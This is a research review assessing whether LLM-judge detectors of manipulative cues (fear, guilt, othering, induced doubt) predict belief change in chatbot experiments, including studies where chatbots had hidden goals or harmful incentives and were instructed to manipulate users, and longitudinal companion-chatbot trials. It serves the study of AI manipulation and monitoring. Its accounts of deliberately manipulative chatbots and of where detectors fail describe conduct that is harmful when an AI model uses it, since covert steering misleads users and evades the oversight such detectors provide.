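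| **Sample** | 1,100 people with both ratings, one conversation each. This gives a 91% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.10. If the true value is zero, there is an 83% chance that the whole 95% interval will fall between −0.10 and 0.10. |
| **Exclusions** | Technical failures and chats with fewer than five chatbot messages, removed before anyone runs the detector. The team reports how many people in each arm quit before the second rating. |
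| **Main test** | ANCOVA of final belief on prior belief, topic, number of messages, arm and score. The team reports the partial correlation with its 95% interval, and the difference in points. |
| **Added value** | The rise in R² for signed shift when the score joins the other predictors, estimated by ten-fold cross-validation. |
| **Secondary tests** | The other seven cues, with Holm's correction; a Spearman correlation; and the difference in average shift between the arms. |
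| **Measurement error** | Two people who don't know the outcomes label 300 random conversations. The team reports the raw correlation beside one corrected for error in the belief ratings. |
| **Interpretation** | Interval wholly above zero: the score tracks movement towards the goal in this setting. Wholly below zero: the relation is reversed. Wholly between −0.10 and 0.10: any relation is too weak for the intended use, even if it isn't zero. Anything else: inconclusive. |

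## The Google DeepMind study of 10,101 participants

Researchers at Google DeepMind have already run a much larger experiment that resembles the plan for studying fear appeals. Akbulut and colleagues instructed some chatbots to use manipulative cues, counted the cues, and measured the effects on the people who talked to the chatbots. When the subject was public policy, the instruction more than tripled the rate of cues but barely affected how many people's beliefs grew stronger. The instruction affected beliefs more in finance and health, but the researchers didn't report cue rates for those subjects.

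### What participants did

The researchers ran nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). In each study, they randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of these groups:

- **Explicit steering:** the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and an instruction to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
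- **Non-explicit steering:** the chatbot had a hidden goal but no instruction to use cues. Its prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Information cards:** participants had no chatbot and read short arguments that favoured one side.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting for at least five exchanges or reading the cards. Because the cards were also one-sided, comparing the two groups measures the chatbot's effect relative to biased reading material, not its total effect.

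The topics and tasks depended on the domain. In public policy, people discussed a proposal from their own country, such as ending tax breaks for private schools in the UK. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or a local equivalent) to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. Afterwards they could keep an extra $1 or invest it in their chosen strategy, and could ask to discuss that strategy with a financial adviser. In health, they compared two supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy and a gentler one that takes over an hour. They could then trade some of their bonus for a trial or ask to consult a health adviser.

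Participants learned in a debriefing that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented. Until then they believed that real money was at stake, so their choices are better evidence than stated intentions, although the sums were tiny. King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

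Completing some of the tasks is also a doubtful sign of manipulation. Asking for an adviser could protect someone from a bad investment. The petition and the campaign group always matched the participant's final view, so people could act for the chatbot's side only if they had ended up agreeing with it. The petition and donation results therefore partly reflect participants' beliefs.

The researchers turned each belief shift into a yes-or-no outcome. For people who already leaned the chatbot's way or were neutral, they checked whether the belief had strengthened, meaning it had moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 40 and hears arguments against a policy has to finish at 20 or below, while someone who starts at 96 and hears arguments in favour needs to move only 2 points. For people who leaned the other way, they checked whether the belief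 had flipped to the chatbot's side of 50, so a move from 51 to 49 was enough. These thresholds make the results easy to report, but they discard much of the information in the ratings and make small effects harder to detect.

### How the judge counted cues

The judge looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, othering, and doubt about the user's surroundings. The researchers took them from the longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

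Some of the definitions require the judge to know facts that aren't in the conversation. A message counts as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. A chatbot arguing against police use of facial recognition might warn that the technology has put innocent people in jail. This has happened, so the judge has to decide whether the warning goes beyond the evidence. Doubt about the user's surroundings is defined more loosely and covers questioning information from other people, institutions or the media, even if the questions are fair.

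To check the judge, the researchers collected 5,401 labels, mostly from crowd workers, for 499 chatbot replies from 271 conversations. On clear examples, the judge's accuracy was 0.948, about 93% of its flags were correct, and it found about 94% of the cues. Its accuracy on the challenge set was 0.573, which probably understates its accuracy on ordinary replies because that set contained no obvious negatives. But the low figure also means that a stricter or looser reading of the definitions could change the cue rates considerably.

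The researchers reported cue rates only for public policy because they had validated the judge only on replies from that domain. This was sensible, since the same words can be harder to classify in other domains. Telling someone that a sleeping tablet leaves 30% of users groggy could be honest advice or an attempt to scare them into choosing a competing product. But the published results don't show whether explicit steering raised cue rates as much in finance and health.

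The researchers also ran the chatbot with simulated users, whose prompts varied how much they knew about the topic and how readily they resisted. The judge found far more cues in these conversations:

| Share of replies with at least one cue | Real participants | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit steering** | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| **Non-explicit steering** | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| **Chatbot told only to help the user decide** | Not tested | 1.9% |

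Under both kinds of steering, cues were more than twice as common in the simulations as with real participants, though the two kinds ranked in the same order. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated people behave differently in conversation. A developer that relied on simulated users would have seriously overestimated how often real participants encountered cues.

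The 1.9% rate suggests that the judge raises few false alarms on ordinary helpful replies. Doubt about the user's surroundings made up a larger share of the cues in that group, perhaps because a helpful chatbot sometimes has good reason to question a source. False alarms could still be more common when a chatbot argues for one side, but they would have to be far more common under explicit steering to explain the whole gap between 8.8% and 30.3%.

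### More cues but similar effects in public policy

Among people who were neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way, belief strengthened for 371 of 660 under explicit steering and 377 of 684 under non-explicit steering. With the cards, it strengthened for 312 of 666. The difference between the two chatbots is:

371/660 − 377/684 = 56.2% − 55.1% = 1.1 percentage points

Its standard error is:

√(0.562 × 0.438 / 660 + 0.551 × 0.449 / 684) = 2.7 points

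The 95% confidence interval is therefore 1.1 ± 1.96 × 2.7, or about −4 to +6 points.

The chatbot's advantage over the cards did not grow in proportion to its use of cues. Non-explicit steering used cues in 8.8% of replies and beat the cards by 8.3 points. Explicit steering used 3.4 times as many cues, so a proportional advantage would have been about 28 points, with belief strengthening for 75% of people. The actual figure was 56%. An auditor who assumed that persuasiveness was proportional to cue rate would have greatly overestimated the effect of explicit steering.

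The comparison between groups doesn't rule out a worthwhile effect of encountering cues, because many people in both groups probably encountered some. Suppose each conversation had five chatbot replies and the cues fell at random. The chance of at least one cue would be 1 − 0.697⁵ = 84% under explicit steering and 1 − 0.912⁵ = 37% under non-explicit steering. Because these differ by only 47 percentage points, the difference in outcomes between groups would be about half the effect of encountering a cue. An interval of −4 to +6 points for the difference between groups would then become roughly −9 to +14 points for the effect on people who encountered a cue. This calculation is rough, since some conversations were longer and cues probably cluster in certain conversations.

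The calculation also assumes that the chatbots differed only in their cues, which is unlikely. The paper mentions the instruction not to deceive only for non-explicit steering, so the other chatbot may have been less constrained in what it could claim. Invented facts would probably make a chatbot more persuasive without necessarily containing any of the eight cues. But a chatbot told to use guilt and fear may have less room for evidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that information was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition. These differences could hide a real effect of the cues or make one appear where there is none. Giving both chatbots the same instruction about honesty would have removed one of them.

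The other public-policy outcomes were similar. Among people who started on the opposite side, about 49% switched sides under explicit steering, 46% under non-explicit steering and 31% with the cards. Petition and donation rates for the two chatbots were within 2 percentage points of each other. Significantly more people signed a petition with either chatbot than with the cards, but not significantly more donated.

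Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller study with a similar result. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help, but the company found no significant difference in how much the two models influenced people. Of the 610 UK participants, 421 talked to a chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models.

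Google DeepMind's safety framework sets a threshold for models that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. To judge whether a model is near this threshold, the company relies mainly on effects measured in the experiments with people, and doesn't treat cue rates as a substitute.

### Finance and health

The pattern from public policy doesn't hold everywhere. The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the counts and odds ratios in the paper.

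| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
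| **Health:** belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In finance, explicit steering strengthened beliefs more often than non-explicit steering, by 7.4 points (95% interval about 2 to 13). In health, it strengthened beliefs more often by 8.7 points and flipped them more often by 14.4 points. All three differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple tests. The two chatbots differed on three of the six belief measures and none of the six behaviour measures.

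The study does not rule out an effect of cues on beliefs, but it is too early to credit cues with the effects in health, because participants' ratings of the chatbots suggest another explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in health rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more knowledgeable (3.32 compared with 2.78) and more helpful (3.16 compared with 2.71) than the non-explicitly steered one, and they found it less repetitive. In public policy, the two chatbots got almost identical ratings for knowledge and helpfulness. The health prompt for non-explicit steering may have produced a dull chatbot, which would also explain why it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. But participants gave these ratings after the chat, and some may have rated the chatbot more highly because it had persuaded them.

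Comparing domains is difficult for a different reason. King reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people about health. This is true relative to the cards, but explicit steering strengthened belief for a larger share of people in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The ranking reverses because the paper measures effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another:

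finance: (316/328) / (99/489) = 4.76

health: (333/234) / (315/231) = 1.04

Much of the gap comes from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and strengthened belief for 58% of readers, while the finance cards looked like notes from analysts and did so for only 17%. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the cards could explain part of the pattern. They also suggest that finance participants understood the investments better after asking questions, in which case some of the chatbot's advantage came from ordinary teaching.

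Anyone validating a detector should therefore test it in each domain where it will be used, with a comparison group kept as similar as possible across domains.

### Which cues went with belief change

The researchers also checked whether people whose conversations contained a particular cue were more likely to change their beliefs. Fear and guilt appeals correlated negatively with belief change, while othering and induced doubt correlated positively. These results come from the corrected version of the paper, which has a footnote about an error in how the researchers had filtered the data.

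The signs matter because fear, guilt and othering were the most common cues, and a total that combines them could hide effects in opposite directions. Suppose one cue raises the share of people whose beliefs strengthen, by 5 percentage points, and another lowers it by the same amount. A chatbot that uses both equally often would look no more persuasive than one that uses neither, and the overall cue rate would appear useless even though each cue had an effect. A detector's developers should therefore test its cues separately before giving up on it.

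The individual correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. The researchers randomised the chatbot's instructions, not the cues in each conversation, so a negative correlation for fear appeals could mean that they backfire or that the chatbot used them on people who were already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct these correlations for multiple tests, so one or two of the 32 (eight cues by four outcomes) could be significant by chance.

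A new experiment could reasonably start from the positive correlations with othering and doubt, and randomly include or omit one of these cues at a fixed point in the conversation. Until someone runs such an experiment, it would be a mistake to tell developers that fear appeals are harmless or that removing othering would make a chatbot less persuasive.

### Differences between countries

The studies included 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US on 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference on 7 of 12. (The paper's text gives this figure as 9 of 14, but its detailed results contain only 12 such comparisons.)

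In public policy and health, people in India were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act afterwards, for example by donating or paying for a trial. A detector tested against beliefs in one country could therefore poorly predict what people in another country will do. In public policy, American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

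These results don't show that AI manipulation works better in some countries than others. The researchers combined the chatbot groups with the card group when they compared countries, so the differences could reflect how people respond to any one-sided information, or to a request for part of their bonus. They would have had to compare the chatbot's advantage over the cards across countries to find out whether its own effect varied.

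The topics also differed, with Indian participants discussing farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers, and Americans discussing public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and facial recognition. Someone whose family farms may have firmer views about subsidies than most people have about a broadcaster's budget. The health studies used the same supplements everywhere, so differences between countries are easier to attribute to the participants, although recruitment and the value of the bonus may still have varied. King reports that Google DeepMind has released the materials needed to repeat the studies, which would allow other researchers to test the same topic in several countries and count cues in all three domains.

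## Four published detection methods tested against belief change

Google DeepMind's researchers counted cues with a judge they built for that study. Shen and colleagues instead took detection methods from earlier research, ran them on conversations with 1,035 people, and checked whether the scores correlated with how much each person's belief changed. Scores from four methods for detecting manipulation or deception had almost no correlation with belief change. This is one of the most direct tests of the question so far, but the design made detection so difficult that even a perfect detector could have failed.

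### An adviser with a hidden incentive

Participants in the US and UK chose an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated a related statement before and after a conversation of five to ten turns with GPT-4o.

Two thirds of the participants talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial. If a participant wrote that they felt alone, the harmful chatbot tried to make them rely on it, while the prosocial one encouraged them to seek support from people. The other third talked to a neutral chatbot instructed to give balanced pros and cons. Each of the three chatbots came in a generic version and a personalised version that had information about the participant's background, personality and values, making six conditions.

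The tactics came from PUPPET, a taxonomy of manipulation that the researchers developed for the study. It first classifies an influence as manipulative or not, based on how hidden it is, which vulnerabilities it exploits and how closely it targets the individual. It then classifies the influence as wrong or not, based on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is and whether the result can be reversed. PUPPET lists 17 tactics in three families: emotional tactics such as guilt and flattery, attention tactics such as scarcity, and social tactics such as appeals to authority. Before each reply, the software drew one tactic at random from each family, and a chatbot with a hidden incentive could use one of the three or none.

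The table gives the average belief shift in each group that had a hidden incentive. Positive numbers mean movement towards the incentive.

| | Generic chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful incentive** | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| **Prosocial incentive** | −2.8 | −0.4 |

The direction of the incentive had a large effect, and personalisation had little. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prosocial chatbots had less room to change minds because many people already agreed with them.

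They also report that the four groups together shifted by 5.8 points, significantly more than the 1.4 points in the neutral groups. But the mean of the four averages in the table is only 4.2. The 5.8 is consistent with reversing the signs of the two prosocial averages, which would count movement away from a prosocial incentive as success. With the signs in the table, the advantage over the neutral chatbots is about 2.8 points (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 5.7). The study is therefore good evidence that harmful incentives steer people, but not that prosocial ones do.

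A smaller experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people found an average absolute shift of 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 in the main study. The similar averages suggest that the size of the shifts holds for Gemini, but the sample, split across six conditions, is too small to show whether the differences between conditions also hold.

### What the detectors scored

The researchers turned each method into a prompt, had a language model score every conversation, and correlated the scores with absolute belief shift. They also tested a 1-to-5 rating of overall persuasiveness, which they credit to a 2025 study by Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana. The intervals below are approximate and assume each method scored all 1,035 conversations.

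| Method | Original material | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MentalManip:** manipulation, yes or no | Film dialogue | −0.022 | −0.08 to 0.04 |
| **CLAIM:** manipulation, yes or no | Courtroom transcripts | 0.039 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| **AI-LieDar:** truthfulness, three levels | Simulated conversations | 0.007 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| **PersuSafety:** any unethical strategy | Simulated conversations | about −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.04 |
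| **Overall persuasiveness,** 1 to 5 | Persuasive conversations | 0.137 | 0.08 to 0.20 |

Separate ratings of the chatbot's truthfulness, authenticity and fairness also had correlations close to zero, from −0.049 to 0.018.

For all four detectors, the intervals exclude a correlation above about 0.10. The equivalent difference in points depends on how many conversations a detector flags. The absolute shifts had a standard deviation of about 16 points, calculated from their average and the spread of the signed shifts. If MentalManip flagged half the conversations, its interval rules out flagged users moving more than about 1.3 points further than the others. If it flagged only 2%, which is plausible for a method designed for film dialogue, flagged users could have moved 4.5 points further.

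The persuasiveness rating was the only significant predictor, and testing several methods is unlikely to explain its result. The relationship is still weak, with the rating accounting for about 2% of the variation in how people ranked by absolute belief shift. A judge that reads the whole conversation might also base this rating partly on the user's replies, so the score could partly reflect the outcome it is meant to predict.

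Shen and colleagues call existing judges linguistic classifiers because these judges measure features of the text. They write that the results do not mean the methods are "ineffective at their intended tasks", such as detecting deceptive language or flagging unethical strategies.

### What a perfect detector would have scored

Absolute shift ignores direction, whereas Akbulut and colleagues counted only changes towards the chatbot's goal.

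This choice matters a great deal here because people who talked to a neutral chatbot also moved, in both directions. The typical size of a shift, regardless of direction, can be calculated from each group's average and standard deviation:

with a hidden incentive: √(5.83² + 22.11²) = 22.9 points

neutral chatbot: √(1.44² + 22.05²) = 22.1 points

Whether a chatbot had a hidden incentive is therefore of almost no use in predicting how far someone's belief shifted. The next table gives the estimated correlation for an imaginary detector that always identifies the chatbot's incentive correctly and uses no other information. The estimates for absolute shift assume that the distribution of shifts has a similar shape in each group.

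| What the perfect detector identifies | Correlation with absolute shift | Correlation with signed shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Any hidden incentive** | about 0.02 | under 0.10 |
| **A harmful hidden incentive** | about 0.04 | about 0.2 |

CLAIM's correlation of 0.039 is about what a perfect detector of harmful incentives would have achieved, but this doesn't mean that CLAIM was good at finding them, because the test could hardly distinguish a good detector from a useless one. The exception would be a detector that also picked up differences between conversations in the same condition, as the persuasiveness rating probably did.

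Some of the belief change in the neutral groups may come from the measurement itself. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories, notes that explaining a belief can make people reflect on it, so the measured change may depend on whether they give their first rating before or after explaining it. No detector that reads the chatbot's messages could predict this change.

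Combining the harmful and prosocial conditions also made the test harder for detectors. Both kinds of chatbot chose from the same 17 tactics under the same instructions, so a detector that recognised every tactic would probably have flagged both about equally often. Yet beliefs moved about 10 points towards the harmful incentives and hardly at all towards the prosocial ones. This result supports the researchers' broader argument, because it shows that the same tactics can accompany very different effects depending on what the chatbot is promoting, which a list of tactics doesn't include.

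One language model also did all the scoring, without retraining and with prompts written for other material. A model that fails to detect friendly steering would miss it under every prompt, so the near-zero results don't independently confirm each other. Human raters did detect the steering in a small sample, where they scored how far the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive at an average of 4.5 out of 5 in the conditions that had one and 1.4 in the neutral conditions. A separate judge given the same instructions averaged only 2.2 and 1.2. A prompt written for other material could miss even more, and its correlation with belief change would then reflect poor detection as well as any weak link between tactics and beliefs.

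Much of this could be checked with the same conversations. An analyst could keep only the roughly 345 people whose chatbot had a harmful incentive, use signed shift, adjust for the first rating, and report how often each detector flagged a conversation. That sample would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

The tactics available for the chatbot's first reply were drawn at random, so they didn't depend on anything the participant had done. Comparing people whose chatbot could have used guilt in that reply with those whose chatbot couldn't would therefore avoid the problem of chatbots adapting to resistant users. But guilt was one of eight emotional levers, so it would have been available with only about 86 of the 690 people who had a manipulative chatbot, and the chatbot often chose something else. The comparison could detect only a very large effect, although a bigger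 study could use the same method.

### Asking a model to predict the shift

Shen and colleagues also had four language models predict each participant's second rating from the first rating and the conversation. In a second version, the models also received the participant's profile.

The table below shows the results without profiles. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The last column shows how much each model reduces the squared error compared with predicting the average shift for everyone. For GPT-4o, this is 1 − (19.98 / 22.4)², or 20%.

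| Model | Correlation | Average error | Typical error | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 20% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 | 4% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 10% |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 | 10% |

A correlation can be misleading. Llama ranked people about as well as GPT-4o did, but the shifts it predicted were too large on average, so it was barely better than a constant guess. Predicting that nobody would change their mind gives an average error of 15.7 points, slightly lower than Gemini's or Llama's.

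Adding profiles changed each correlation by at most 0.04, and only DeepSeek's clearly improved. Age, income and personality may matter little once a model knows what someone believed and what they wrote in the conversation.

The 0.46 for GPT-4o's predictions and the 0.137 for the persuasiveness rating are not directly comparable because they use different outcomes. The paper describes absolute shift as the target of both tests, but it compared the models' predictions with signed shifts. With signed shift, the persuasiveness rating's correlation was 0.095. The predicting models were also given each person's first rating, while the detection prompts included nothing equivalent.

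That advantage could account for nearly all of their success because of regression to the mean. Shen and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only the first rating, but the spread of the shifts gives an idea of how well one would do. If first and second ratings are equally spread out, Clifton and Clifton's formula puts the size of the correlation between first rating and shift at:

standard deviation of the shift / (2 × standard deviation of the ratings)

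The shift had a standard deviation of 22.4 points. If the ratings were spread evenly over the whole scale, their standard deviation would be 29, and the first rating alone would predict the shift with a correlation of 0.39. If the ratings' standard deviation were 25, the correlation would be 0.45. A simple formula using only the first rating, without the conversation, could therefore predict the shift about as well as the four models.

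GPT-4o may well have used information from the conversations, and this calculation doesn't show that the models ignored them. Measuring the predictions' incremental validity over the first rating would show how much the conversations contributed. A simpler check is to give the same model the first rating and the statement but no conversation. If its correlation falls only from 0.46 to 0.42, the conversation added very little.

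Forecasters routinely compare their predictions with a baseline. *Change My View?* (2026) asked language models to estimate the chance that someone posting an opinion online would change their mind. It scored the forecasts partly by how much they improved on a baseline that uses only how often people change their minds overall. For belief ratings, the baseline should also use each person's first rating.

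Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, show how much can depend on that rating. They had 391 people in the UK give their opinion on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person's final opinion. When given the person's real first opinion, five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction, although their errors for individuals were often large. When the models had to estimate the first opinion from a profile, all six gave significantly biased final opinions. As in the study of hidden incentives, demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

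Pohl and colleagues also asked the people and the models to rank the comments by how convincing they were. The models' rankings were unrelated to those of the people they were simulating, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. A model can apparently predict someone's final opinion fairly well without identifying which arguments that person found convincing. Reading three comments differs from talking to a manipulative chatbot, but the result is a good reason to check what a model's predictions are based on.

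### Later studies

No later study appears to have run the same detectors or prediction task on a new group of people. The closest follow-up in design is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, by an overlapping team, which used a version of the generic chatbot with a harmful incentive. The researchers stopped classifying tactics from the text after the pilot in which their classifier barely agreed with human annotators. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappas from 0.35 to 0.49). The researchers instead based their warnings on the chatbot's planned tactic, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detector's flags predict belief change.

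Participants who saw no warnings shifted by 15.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the generic harmful chatbot in the original study. One reason is that the team chose the eight statements that had previously produced the largest shifts. It also steered people towards topics they had first rated low, and low ratings tend to rise on their own. These choices don't affect the comparison between people with and without warnings, because the warnings were assigned at random. But a detector tested on these conversations would need a baseline that includes the first rating.

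*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that avoids two of the earlier problems. GPT-5 tried to persuade people of the opposite of what they believed, and another model scored its messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the chatbot's side, adjusting for each person's initial rating. That adjustment was essential because the chatbot always argued against people's starting positions, so any regression to the mean would otherwise have counted as persuasion.

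Among 32 people, those who received more appeals to authority moved less towards the chatbot's side (*p* = 0.048), while appeals to logic and emotion had no significant relation to belief change. Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier study (*p* = 0.031 for authority). Appeals to authority are one of PUPPET's 17 tactics, so this is some evidence that text labels can correlate with belief change, though in the opposite direction to the one a detector's users would expect. The evidence is weak because neither result would remain significant after correcting for testing three kinds of appeal. They also didn't randomise the appeals, and a chatbot may cite more experts when someone is already resisting its argument.

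## Following users over weeks of ordinary use

Shen and colleagues, like Moore and colleagues, measured beliefs straight after a single conversation. Real users may come back to a chatbot every day for months, and they mostly choose what to talk about. A longitudinal study, which measures the same people several times over weeks or months, can show whether an effect builds up or fades, and how often people encounter a cue when no researcher has set the topic. The large longitudinal studies published so far show how much the results of a test of manipulation detectors could depend on repetition and on users' own choices, though none was designed as such a test.

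### Effects that need repetition

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 talked to it once and answered a survey a month later. The researchers adjusted how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for example by expressing feelings or claiming to have had its own experiences.

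After four weeks, people whose chatbot claimed to have feelings were more interested in future AI companionship than people whose chatbot was impersonal, by 5.8 points out of 100. Among people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the difference was 1.3 points and not significant. A study of single conversations could therefore miss the usefulness of a detector that flags such claims, even if a month-long study would show it.

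The results also depended on when in the month they were measured. People found the relationship-seeking models more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, and the most intense version put people off. A correlation can miss a curve like this. If average attachment is 40 with no relationship-seeking cues, 50 with some and 40 with many, and the three groups are equally large and evenly spaced, the correlation between cues and attachment is zero. Plotting the average outcome at each level of exposure would show the curve.

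Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the 95% interval excluded a change of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

Users may also change what they tell the chatbot. *Tailored to you* followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice over five days, and found that personalising the model affected how they sought advice and shared information. Someone who shares more gives the chatbot more to use in later conversations, so the cues they receive in the fourth week may depend on what they said in the first.

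### Emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT, one on the live platform and one as a randomised trial. For both, Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, each a prompt used with a language model to detect a particular emotional cue. Five cover broad themes in a whole conversation, such as loneliness or dependence. Of the other 20, twelve apply to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's, and two to exchanges between them.

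These cues are much broader than manipulation. A user who describes a bad day can trigger a classifier even when the chatbot has done nothing wrong. The classifier closest to a manipulation detector looks for demands on the user, including neediness and clinginess. A false claim that a sale ends tonight would not trigger any of the classifiers. The 20 detailed classifiers also ran only on conversations that a related broad classifier had picked out, so they might not have examined a clingy remark in a conversation about spreadsheets.

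The platform study applied the classifiers to more than 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's voice mode. Very heavy users triggered every classifier more often than a random sample of other voice users did. But most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and for a few people a single cue appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these people, so a study of emotional harm should recruit many heavy users.

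The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a survey about how people saw ChatGPT. They could compare the answers with the classifier results for only about 400 people, because they limited the analysis to heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often, including the ones for seeking support and expressing affection. The researchers reported average rates for each answer rather than a correlation. With 400 people, a correlation would have a margin of error of about ±0.10.

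This is evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves. It is weak evidence about harm, because the survey asked how people felt about ChatGPT, and someone who considers it a friend will write to it affectionately. People also chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

Phang and colleagues looked for change over time by fitting a straight line to the daily rate of each cue for every heavy user with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users showed more and more emotional cues. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in these users' lives caused the increase.

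### A 28-day trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial in full. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The final sample was 981 people, who had 31,857 conversations.

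The table gives estimated differences in scores at the end of the trial, adjusted for people's starting scores. The estimates for voices and topics are also adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT.

| | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialising (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomised:** neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
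| **Randomised:** engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| **Randomised:** personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| **Not randomised:** one standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.11 | +0.04 |

All of these differences are small. The paper reports most of the differences between randomised groups as significant, but its regression table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom for 981 people. The analysis apparently counted each person five times, which would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2. After correcting for this, only the engaging voice's lower dependence and, narrowly, its lower problematic use would remain significant. A second analysis in the paper, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same person, found no significant effect of voice or topic. The links with daily use are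 significant in both analyses and would remain so after the correction.

People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text. Adjusting for daily use could therefore hide any harm the voice does by getting people to use ChatGPT for longer. The intention-to-treat effect includes such harm, so it would be more useful to a company deciding whether to offer the voice.

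The links with usage may not be causal. Time spent using ChatGPT had a correlation of −0.22 with change in socialising, accounting for about 5% of the variation. People who socialised less at the start also went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09). Adjusting for starting scores doesn't fully solve this, because someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may both see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more.

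Participants were slightly less lonely on average after four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that the season could explain this, since everyone in the trial used a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial with a better comparison, in which people either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people, which found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial this small could have missed a modest effect.

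Fang and colleagues analyzed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%. They excluded people who missed surveys, skipped the daily task three days in a row or used the wrong mode. If some people quit because they found the engaging voice unpleasant, the results from those who remained would make the voice look better than it was.

The classifiers found more emotional cues among people who used ChatGPT longer and among those who were lonelier at the start. The published results don't compare the cues each person received with the later change in that person's wellbeing, which is the comparison that would matter most for validating a classifier.

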